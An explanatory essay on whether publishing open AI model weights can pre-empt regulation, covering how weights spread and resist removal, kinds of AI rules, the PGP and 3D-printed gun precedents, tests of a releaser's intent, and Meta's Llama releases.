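# Open-weight release as a fait accompli against AI regulation

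## What open-weight release is and why it cannot be undone

Open-weight release is the publication of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Nobody can recall the copies, so a release can work as a fait accompli, an act completed before others can respond. They must then either accept the result or make the effort to reverse it. This raises the questions of whether developers and advocates release weights partly so that later restrictions come too late, and whether wide circulation makes regulation pointless.

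### Weights, closed models and the label "open source"

A language model or an image generator is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers inside it until it turns inputs into useful outputs, and the finished numbers are called the weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the weights are ordinary files and cheap to copy. Whoever has the files can run and alter the model without paying for the training again.

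The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights to itself. Users reach the model through the developer's chat application or API (an interface through which other software sends requests), and the developer can change or end that access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues describe a seven-step scale, from a model that outsiders cannot access at all to one whose developer publishes weights, data and code without restriction. Models on the first four steps are usually called "closed", even if customers may fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on new data through the developer's interface. From the fifth step on, the developer releases the weights themselves.

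Developers and journalists often call these models "open source", but many specialists object. In software, the term implies that the source code is available under a licence to use, change and share it with few conditions. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Some also attach conditions. Meta's Llama models have a restrictive licence and come with code for running them but not for training them, so Bengio and colleagues do not class them as open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) complain in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that the label often overstates how much a developer has disclosed.

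The Open Source Initiative has a definition of open-source AI, and the Linux Foundation has a framework that grades a release by its components and licences. No single definition is generally accepted, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document that the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety. The definition matters where a law treats "open source" models more leniently. It does not affect whether a release can be undone, since the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

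### From upload to derivative models

To publish a model, the developer first uploads its files to a hosting site. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, lists Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as usual destinations. Each download creates a complete working copy that needs no further contact with the developer.

Some people who download a model upload it again elsewhere unchanged. Others first fine-tune it for a language or a profession, compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits so that it needs less memory (quantisation), or merge its weights with those of other models to make a new one. Merging is the least demanding of these changes. Users can do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merged models make up roughly 30% of the entries on a Hugging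 Face leaderboard for open language models.

Researchers call the results derivative models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and changes them through further training, compression or merging. Derivatives have derivatives of their own, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzes 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reconstructs their family trees. One tree starts from a single IBM model and has 146 descendants, and others are considerably larger. These trees leave out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up some of the large one's abilities without inheriting any of its weights, so an official who tracked copies of the original files would not find it.

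Not everyone who is allowed to download an open-weight model can run it. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest ones take substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune, so the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Compression makes these models easier to run. Other people also re-upload the compressed copies under their own accounts and on other sites, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) documents that those copies remain available after the original is removed.

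### What removal from a hosting site achieves

Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are available for public download, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback ...". Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which makes downloadable copies hard to find for some people and significantly hinders many casual malicious users. Motivated actors can still get the model if somebody has rehosted it elsewhere or kept it on a local disk.

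Two Microsoft releases are examples. In April 2024 the company's researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a family of models that generate and edit images, on 22 July 2026, according to the project's log (Microsoft, 2026). One of those models later disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face page, and an unaffiliated user posted an unaltered archived copy, according to Hugging Face's *Mage-Flow* mirror page.

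Users can also organise. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreate the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users, given notice of the ban, worked together to archive the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. All three cases support the half of the statement about motivated actors. They provide no evidence on the other half, because nobody in them counted the people who looked for a model, failed to find it and gave up.

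### Which powers the developer loses and which it keeps

A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, strengthen the safeguards and shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses each of these powers over every downloaded copy. They oppose publishing the weights of the most capable systems, but Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at a company that publishes open weights, similarly conclude that the developer cannot see who uses the model, trace a particular misuse to its source or take the release back.

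Thousands of servers already run open models outside the security controls of the big AI platforms, and researchers found models without guardrails on hundreds of them, according to Vicens's January 2026 Reuters story, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*.

Repairs also become voluntary. When the host of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but Tse and colleagues stress that it reaches only those who choose to install it, while the flaw stays in every product built on the old version. Labels on AI-generated content become voluntary too. A hosted service can watermark each output, but a person running the model at home can leave the watermark off.

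Built-in safeguards can also be removed. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that it had stripped them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the Irish Times republished the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards unintentionally. Toh and Jain infer that a safety evaluation of the published model reveals little about models derived from it, which nobody has to evaluate before use. Researchers have also stripped the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning interface, but the provider of a closed model can notice this and revoke access.

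After release, the developer keeps some control through the licence, which can forbid certain uses but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms explicitly prohibited this. A permissive licence can also work against a developer that changes its mind. Microsoft had published Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which allows redistribution, and the user who re-posted it relied on that permission.

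The other is the next release, which a developer can hold back, delay or let out in stages. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are out.

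### Abilities that appear after release

Safety evaluations before release measure a model as it is at that time, but training methods keep improving. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anyone who has the weights can apply these techniques, including ones invented after the model's release. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, a public dataset of about a thousand worked solutions gave developers a cheap way to teach an existing model to reason at length before answering. Meta's tests at release could not have covered this method.

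According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), so little data can do so much because the ability to reason is already present in the pretrained weights, since the text a model learns from is full of argument, and later training draws it out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, from creation, which extends what it can do. A better test score alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

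If later training mostly draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining, it can add only so much to a published model. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a set of mathematics problems just beyond the reach of certain base models, supports this for small models. Open models of up to 8 billion parameters still did poorly on it after later training, which suggests that the training had refined old abilities and added few new ones. It is uncertain whether this holds for models many times that size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that light fine-tuning fails to teach a really new skill, and that full fine-tuning teaches one only if it runs for about as long as pretraining did, which amounts to continued pretraining. An actor with a large budget could do that to somebody else's published weights.

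The score on release day is therefore a minimum. Later work can raise the model's abilities above that level at some expense, and no one can measure in advance how far. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through further training, and should set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. The most durable precaution they find is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can restore an ability that the model never acquired. Even then, a user can give the model the missing information through documents or a search tool.

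### Four kinds of rule

A government can try to restrict the training, publication, hosting or use of AI models, and copies already in circulation affect each kind of restriction differently.

Rules on training apply before any weights exist, and lawmakers have usually tied them to the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, as Toh and Jain summarise it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

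Rules on publication might require particular tests before a developer posts a model's weights, or forbid public download above some level of capability, as Toh and Jain propose for their top tier. If thousands of people have already saved a model, such rules come too late to prevent those copies.

Rules on hosting apply to the sites that store and distribute models, which are few and within a government's reach. These sites already moderate the models they host to some degree. Gorwa and Veale (2023) examined how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai dealt with several incidents, and judged models unusually hard to moderate because a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool.

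Rules on use apply to what people do with a model, whichever copy they hold. The law can ban a use without banning distribution of the tools for it, as with sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that sharing such images without consent was illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the EU and the UK have since taken steps against apps that "nudify" people in photographs. The EU's ban began to apply in December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

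## What counts as releasing to forestall a rule

Releasing a model's weights can obstruct a later rule even if the developer never considered regulation. Showing that the developer released them to forestall the rule requires evidence of its motives as well as of what happened to the weights.

### Fait accompli and foreclosure

Scholars of international relations use the term fait accompli for taking something from another state without fighting a war over it. The political scientist Dan Altman applies it to land in the book *Taking Territory*. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's announcement of the book, states that attempted conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas challengers today more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war. In coercion, a state makes threats until its opponent hands something over, while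 in a fait accompli the challenger takes the land first and bets that the opponent will not think it worth retaking.

Publishing a model's weights ahead of a rule puts a government in a similar position, but the comparison is loose in two ways. No government can retrieve every copy of a file, whereas an army can retake land, though with losses. The developer may also have had no government in mind, whereas a state that seizes a border district obviously means to take something from its neighbour. Anyone who calls a release a fait accompli in the full sense therefore has to show intent. In most of Altman's cases, the seizure itself shows it.

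A release forecloses a rule if it makes the rule impossible, useless or too difficult to adopt, whether or not anyone intended that effect. Copies in circulation might make a ban on publishing that model useless. Entrenchment, the resistance that builds up as users and firms come to depend on a model, might make the ban too difficult to adopt, even if officials could enforce it. Foreclosure is a matter of degree, since copies in circulation weaken a rule on publication far more than a rule on use.

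### Motive, effect and argument

People who say that a developer "presented regulators with a fait accompli" may be making any of three claims.

One criterion is that the developer released the model in order to forestall a rule. The evidence for this is what the decision-makers knew, said and wrote, preferably before the release.

Another kind of claim is that lawmakers dropped or weakened a rule because the model was already out, whatever its developer had intended. This is hard to establish because it requires judging what the lawmakers would have done if the model had not been released.

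The last concerns the argument, made after a release, that the release is a reason not to regulate. It is easy to prove from a speech or letter that someone made this argument. But that person may have had no part in the release, and whoever released the model may not have intended to prevent regulation.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. A developer can try to block a rule and fail, or block one by accident. But if legislators drop a bill because they are persuaded the rule would be useless, the argument has blocked the rule, even if it would have worked.

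### Lobbying, growing "too big to ban", giveaways and leaks

Officials can reject a company's lobbying and still adopt the rule, but an open-weight release changes what the rule could achieve whether or not it persuades anyone. Many companies lobby and release models at the same time, which is one reason observers confuse the two.

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes a closer parallel. It uses the term for going into a line of business where changing the law is an important part of the plan, and its examples include Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and DraftKings. Some of these companies entrench themselves on purpose. They start in a legal gray area, grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond, and mobilise their users for political support if regulators do take aim at them. A city that is willing to bear the complaints can still stop Uber's service by ordering it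 off the streets, whereas released weights go on working on other people's machines after the developer has complied with an order, gone bankrupt or changed its mind. The aims also differ, since the companies that Pollman and Barry describe generally need the law to change, and someone who releases a model to forestall a rule needs it to stay as it is. A developer could still combine the two strategies by publishing weights and counting on the firms that build on them to protest against any restriction.

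Companies also give products away to take revenue from rivals who charge for theirs, or to raise demand for something else they sell. They would have these motives even if no government had ever proposed a rule, but the free download looks the same as one meant to forestall a rule.

When a model leaks, its developer has not chosen to release it publicly. Copies of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant for approved researchers, leaked online in 2023. A leak can prevent a rule or give people grounds to argue that regulation comes too late, but it isn't evidence that the developer wanted either outcome.

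### PGP and Senate Bill 266

The clearest case of someone publishing software to forestall a rule predates all the AI models. Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. It uses public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange messages that only the recipient can read, without first agreeing on a secret key over a safe channel.

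In 1991 the US Senate was considering Senate Bill 266, an anticrime bill that Zimmermann called "the Biden bill" after Joe Biden, then a senator. One clause declared it the "sense of Congress" that communications providers and equipment makers should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of calls and data when authorised by law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reproduces the clause and its description from the Congressional Record in *Senate Bill 266* (1991). According to that description, the section would not amend the wiretap laws or give the police new powers, and would only encourage manufacturers to cooperate. The text that alarmed Zimmermann was therefore not binding, and he was worried about what might follow it.

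Zimmermann had written the oldest parts of the program in 1986 and had half-formed plans to build a business on it. According to Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*, he put those plans aside when the bill appeared, worked day and night for months, and later recalled that "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground". On 5 June 1991 he sent the program to a couple of friends to distribute, and the next day it was free on the internet.

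*Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995), from the book that printed PGP's source code, describes a race to get the program out before publishing such software became illegal. Zimmermann made it free "to preempt the possibility that the Government could suppress this technology later". His essay *Why I Wrote PGP*, dated 1991 and updated in 1999, adds that this bill led him to publish, and that a government finds it harder to outlaw strong encryption once many people use it. He was thus relying on copies in circulation to survive a ban, and on a large body of users to make lawmakers reluctant to pass one.

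Neither mechanism had time to affect Senate Bill 266. On 7 June, a day after the upload, EFF's *Senate Anti-Encryption Bill Withdrawn* (1991) reported that the new crime bill replacing S. 266 did not contain the encryption clause. EFF had met that week with the staff of Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the relevant subcommittee, to argue against the clause. The newsletter does not mention PGP, and a program that had been online for a day can hardly have influenced the Senate. Zimmermann himself credits protests by civil libertarians and industry groups. PGP was released to forestall the bill, but it seems to have had no effect on it.

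The program's spread also did not stop Congress from returning to the subject. In 1994 it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. Unlike the 1991 clause, this requirement was binding, and the government could enforce it on phone companies no matter what software people ran at home.

### The investigation and the export rules

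PGP did fall under a different rule that was already in force. The United States classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Copies of PGP were soon abroad, and federal prosecutors in California spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the law. In January 1996 they announced, without giving reasons, that they would not prosecute anyone over the posting of the program.

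His lawyer, Philip Dubois, suggested some possible reasons in a public message (Dubois, 1996). Zimmermann might simply not have broken the law, or the government may have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site is not an export, or that the export law itself is unconstitutional. The software remained available, but the export rule stayed in force, and Dubois warned readers not to conclude that exporting encryption had become legal. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported that the prosecutor, William Keane, gave a similar warning and advised anyone planning to put encryption on the internet to check with the State Department first.

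The publication of PGP's source code as a book may also have influenced the prosecutors. MIT Press published it while the investigation was still running, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. Zimmermann explained in the preface that it would be politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone can find in a library. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) note that the government never challenged the book, and suggest that this is why the case was dropped. Whitfield Diffie is a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and both were then at the computer company Sun Microsystems.

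The government loosened the export rules in stages. In 1992 it agreed to streamline approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month, but PGP's keys were far longer. In 1998 it raised the limit to 56 bits. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how officials retreated at the same time from their demand that products include a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely stop mattering, and the new regulations took effect in January 2000.

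Zimmermann's claims about PGP's influence vary in strength. In 1999 he wrote that the program, along with years of public outcry and industry pressure, "must have worked". In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) credited PGP with starting the decade of conflict that ended with the western democracies dropping their restrictions. He also recalled a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris Sr., a retired National Security Agency official, who told him that the agency had worried when PGP appeared because its source code would teach many people to write strong encryption. This account is second-hand, but it fits the program's later history, in which volunteers around the world rewrote nearly all of Zimmermann's code.

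Diffie and Landau give a longer list of causes, in which PGP has a modest place. The most conspicuous was the internet, which created commercial demand for encryption and made information harder to contain. Next came open-source software, because export officials had designed their policy for finished products from identifiable manufacturers and could do little about loose groups of programmers in many countries. Diffie and Landau treat PGP as an early demonstration of how hard such software is to control. Companies that earned more than half their revenue abroad wanted to sell secure products, and several European governments lost patience after learning of American communications surveillance. A mathematician's free-speech lawsuit threatened the legal basis of the controls, a bill to loosen them had passed five House committees, and Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for a presidential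 campaign. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* likewise credits a long, coordinated effort by industry groups, privacy advocates and technologists.

The timing also suggests that the release was not decisive. The controls lasted more than eight years after it, and for most of that time they had the effect officials wanted. American companies that needed foreign customers usually built a single version of each product, with encryption weak enough to export, and sold it at home too. Diffie and Landau judged in 2000 that encryption protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. Anyone who cared enough could get PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software, which the controls governed.

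PGP may have helped prevent a domestic ban on strong encryption, which would have been worse than the export controls. In 1994 the FBI's director spoke of seeking legislation if wiretaps stopped working, but Diffie and Landau write that nobody made a serious effort to get Congress to regulate the use of cryptography directly. It is unclear from the record whether widespread use deterred officials from trying or such a law never had a chance. PGP seems to have made the export controls look futile earlier than they otherwise would have, though commerce and the internet would probably have brought them down in any case. Even that result is not permanent. In 2021 Zimmermann complained that Australia, Britain, the United States and other democracies were again pushing against end-to-end encryption.

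### The gun files of 2013

Defense Distributed, which Cody Wilson founded to publish designs for homemade guns, is a second case with an openly political purpose. On 5 May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a handgun that people could make on a 3D printer. The law review article *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* recounts that three days later the State Department demanded that Wilson take down the files, saying they were technical data covered by arms export controls, the same body of law that investigators had used against Zimmermann. Wilson complied, but the group said people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. "I mean, we win," Wilson told Popular Science (2013), which found copies on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay.

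Wilson's aims went beyond one export rule. Goldhaber, in *US Presidency*, quotes him dismissing hopes for gun reform after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, by saying, "The internet will serve guns." The same year, a judge halted renewed publication of the files. Wilson answered in WNYC Studios' *The Battle Over 3-D Guns* that the files were in the public domain and said, "You can adjust your politics to this reality." His statements supply both the motive and the argument, but they don't establish whether publishing the files had any effect.

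Wilson was largely right about the files themselves. After he lost twice in court, the government abandoned its position in a 2018 settlement and let him resume publication. When a Seattle judge then ordered him to stop, activists put the files on another website (Fortune, 2018), and no official has found a way to recall them.

Governments kept regulating untraceable guns after files for printing them were released. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute the files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers, *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. Defense Distributed lost its challenge to that law in a federal appeals court in February 2026 and asked the Supreme Court to take the case in August, Josh C reports in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. California is suing a group that hosts newer designs. Other officials targeted physical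 goods. A 2022 federal rule required serial numbers and background checks for gun kits. After the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025, the largest kit sellers closed, which nearly wiped out the market, according to Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026). Until then, kits had accounted for most of the untraceable guns in the country. Several states, including California and New York, now want to restrict the printers, Tom's Hardware reports in *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*.

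In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held the kit rule unconstitutional and blocked its enforcement against Defense Distributed and members of an allied group for some products. According to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026), the judge relied on the right to bear arms and the vagueness of the rule, not on the existence of the files. Printing a gun at home remains legal under federal law and in most states, and Reason, a magazine sympathetic to the hobby, describes it as booming.

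Some of the official inaction has a simpler explanation. Andy Greenberg, the Wired journalist who broke the Liberator story, told WNYC that the media and politicians largely forgot about printed guns when nobody was killed with one. This resembles Altman's small seizures, which the other side lets pass because they do too little harm. So lawmakers who leave a release alone have not necessarily concluded that acting would be useless.

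### Four tests of intent

Zimmermann and Wilson stated their motives. Companies seldom do, so judging theirs requires several kinds of evidence. Four tests are useful, and the two precedents give some idea of how far to trust each one.

The most direct evidence is a statement of purpose by the releaser, which counts for more if it could hurt the person who makes it. Zimmermann wrote about preempting the government while he was under criminal investigation, but he chose his words carefully. He admitted trying to get ahead of a future ban at home, which was not the offence prosecutors were investigating. He also wanted PGP to spread all over the world, he wrote in 2021, but "I couldn't say that out loud" at the time because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. After prosecutors dropped the case, his lawyer called the release "a political statement" in The Irish Times, while still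 denying that Zimmermann had exported the program intentionally. Because a releaser with a lawyer may have legal reasons to keep quiet, silence is weak evidence that they had no such purpose.

Statements can also exaggerate an intent to forestall a rule. The explanations that writers quote from Zimmermann mostly date from after he released PGP, when it had become a cause and he its leading figure, and people tend to remember their motives as clearer than they were. In a company, the chief executive, the policy team and the researchers who wanted their work published may each have had a different reason for the release. A message between colleagues before the release would be better evidence than an open letter after it.

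Timing against a pending rule is easier to check. A release shortly before a vote suggests a connection if the releaser knew of the rule and the rule would have affected the release. But an AI developer may publish several models a year, and some legislature is nearly always considering a bill on AI, so many releases will fall just before a vote by chance. A departure from the developer's normal schedule is better evidence. Zimmermann's case is strong here because he rushed, and by his own account the code was clumsier for it. Even a developer that rushes may not be trying to stop the rule. It may accept that the rule is coming and want to get one more product out before it has to comply.

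It also helps to ask whether commercial motives already explain the release. If publishing a model wins customers, weakens a rival or attracts researchers, an outsider does not need to suppose a political aim to explain it. If the release cost the developer money and brought no evident return, the developer must have had some other motive. PGP looks political by this standard, since Zimmermann had no funding, gave up his business plans and risked a felony charge. For large companies, somebody can nearly always construct a commercial rationale, which makes a political motive unnecessary to the explanation but does not rule it out. In the businesses that Pollman and Barry describe, the two motives cannot be separated, because a favourable law is part of the commercial plan.

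The remaining test is whether the developer kept releasing when its incentives changed. If a company says it publishes weights on principle but stops as soon as its models become valuable enough to sell, its earlier releases look more like business decisions than attempts to settle a political question. Zimmermann, by contrast, published the source code as a book when stopping would have been safer. Wilson took down the files under threat in 2013, but went to court for the right to post them again and resumed when the settlement allowed it.

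This test takes years to produce evidence, and neither outcome is conclusive. A developer may stop releasing models because one release was enough to forestall a rule, because its newer models are more dangerous, or because the law now forbids publication. It may continue because stopping would damage the reputation it has built on openness.

A credible statement of purpose, made before the release by the people who decided on it, could be enough to establish the motive. Timing, commercial interest and later conduct can only make that motive more or less likely, and they are most persuasive when they support the same conclusion. None of these tests bears on whether a rule failed because of the release, as the fate of Senate Bill 266 illustrates.

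### Independent publishers of AI models

Independent publishers of AI models would be the most likely to speak as openly as Zimmermann did, since they have less revenue to protect than companies and fewer lawyers. But none of them appears to have made a first-hand statement, as plain as his, that they put a model online so that a later law would come too late.

The closest known behaviour came from Civitai users, who archived image models when the site announced its ban. They were plainly trying to defeat a restriction, but it was imposed by a website rather than a government, and they were saving models that others had already published. Their archiving does not show why the original creators published those models.

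The lack of open statements of this purpose may mean that few people have it, or that those who do see no advantage in announcing it. Someone who publishes a model without safeguards has an obvious reason to be discreet, much as Zimmermann did. For the companies that release the most capable open-weight models, the evidence of purpose is mainly remarks that executives made for other reasons, the timing of the releases, what the companies stood to gain and what they did next.

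## Meta's releases from LLaMA to Muse Spark Open

Meta's motives are easier to study than most developers' because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has explained several times why the company publishes weights. Meta has also opened, closed and reopened its main models within a few years, so outsiders can compare his explanations with the company's actions.

### The leak of the first LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Only researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone on the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download the model, according to a mirrored Verge story, *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*.

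Meta's behaviour afterwards suggests that it had not wanted the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta seemed to be filing takedown requests, and GitHub told one user that Meta considered the user's copy a copyright infringement. Meta may have known that the requests would achieve little, but it had no need to file them if it wanted the model to spread widely.

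In June, two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the matter (U.S. Senate, 2023). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They accused Meta of carelessness, saying it "should have known" the model would spread widely. They also mentioned that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Among other things, they asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API instead, and whether it had a policy on which models the public should not have.

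The senators granted that open models keep a few firms from dominating the field and help researchers find flaws. But they wrote that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". People who call regulation pointless start from the same fact, but the senators concluded that a company must assess the risks before it releases the weights.

Three weeks before the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator, VentureBeat reported. Experts who spoke to the site saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. So by the summer of 2023 Meta knew from experience that weights spread within days, and that members of Congress were considering rules.

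### Llama 2 and the terms of its licence

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its terms, including businesses. The licence (Meta, 2023) gave users a worldwide, royalty-free right to copy, change and pass on the model.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred anyone from using the models or their outputs to train another AI model. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed this if the developer credited Llama and put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must also display the words "Built with Llama".

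The best-known condition requires a company to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model came out. A company that grows past the limit later keeps its rights.

This condition is hard to explain if Meta wanted to forestall regulation. A company trying to make its model too common to restrict would want the businesses with the most users to depend on it, because that would make a ban most disruptive. Meta instead required those businesses to get its permission. The clause makes much more sense as a way to stop other giants from using Meta's research for free. The naming rules are also what one would expect from a company that wants credit and brand recognition.

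### Zuckerberg's reasons in July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, or weights. Zuckerberg published a long letter with the release, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, much of which was about Meta's own interests.

Zuckerberg complained that Apple had long limited what Meta could build, because Meta's apps run on Apple's phones under Apple's rules. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor in the same way for AI. To avoid this, he said Llama had to become an industry standard, with outside developers writing tools for it and chipmakers tuning their hardware to it, and he thought this would happen only if Llama was open. He also pointed out that Meta does not sell access to models, so giving one away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI or Google. And he expected competition to stay so intense that publishing any one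 model would not give away a lasting advantage.

In a passage that LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes, he also made a public-interest case that open source would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. On misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of similar quality, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check because they have more computing power.

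He then addressed the argument that American companies should close their models to keep them from China. His answer, reproduced by the blogger Hasnain in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, was that "this will not work" and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He wrote that adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to make theft difficult.

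Of these reasons, only the one about China is a claim that restriction is futile. The platform, the business model and the industry standard are commercial reasons that would hold even if no government had considered regulating AI. The argument about bad actors is that openness is safer than the alternative, which would be a reason to reject a restriction even if officials could enforce it perfectly.

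The claim about China is also narrow. It concerns theft by a state with a capable intelligence service, and has little bearing on whether a rule would keep a model from fraudsters or amateurs. It depends on poor security at the labs, which they could improve and a law could require them to improve. It also concerns unpublished models. Zuckerberg did not argue in that passage that copies of Llama were already everywhere and that lawmakers should therefore give up.

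### The words "open source" and the AI Act

Meta called Llama 2 "open source", and the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of the term, objected. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* stated that Meta had confused the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The group had asked Meta for a correction, and a year later it complained in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Meta was still using the label for the Llama 3 models. Meta seems to have been more careful in its FAQ, where it answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by describing a "bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no.

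One theory is that Meta kept the "open source" label because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties. In April 2025 the software developer Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, checked the Act's text with the help of a language model. The Act names no particular licences and does not require the Open Source Initiative's definition. Willison, who stressed that he is no lawyer, found the theory credible. In *Case-in-Point*, a commenter on the Initiative's forum argued more forcefully that the exemption is the only large gain the label offers, because the general public hardly knows the term and experts will not be fooled by it. The commenter also noted that Meta's French AI staff had begun pushing the term in 2023, just as the company stepped up its lobbying in the EU.

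Scholars and politicians have raised the same concern. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes "open-washing", in which a firm claims the benefits of the exemption while withholding parts of the model or its documentation, or limiting access through restrictive licences. In April 2025, thirty members of the European Parliament warned the European Commission not to stretch the definition of open source AI to cover models under such licences, and singled out Meta, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge strict definition of open source AI*. In their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), they recalled that Parliament had meant the exemption for systems that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose.

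Willison added an objection to this theory from Steve O'Grady, who pointed out that Meta had misused the term "open source" long before the AI Act, for instance with its custom licence for React in 2017. The forum commenter also underrates how much the term helps Meta with developers. Zuckerberg's plan needed thousands of programmers to build on Llama, and many programmers prefer open source to a vendor's product.

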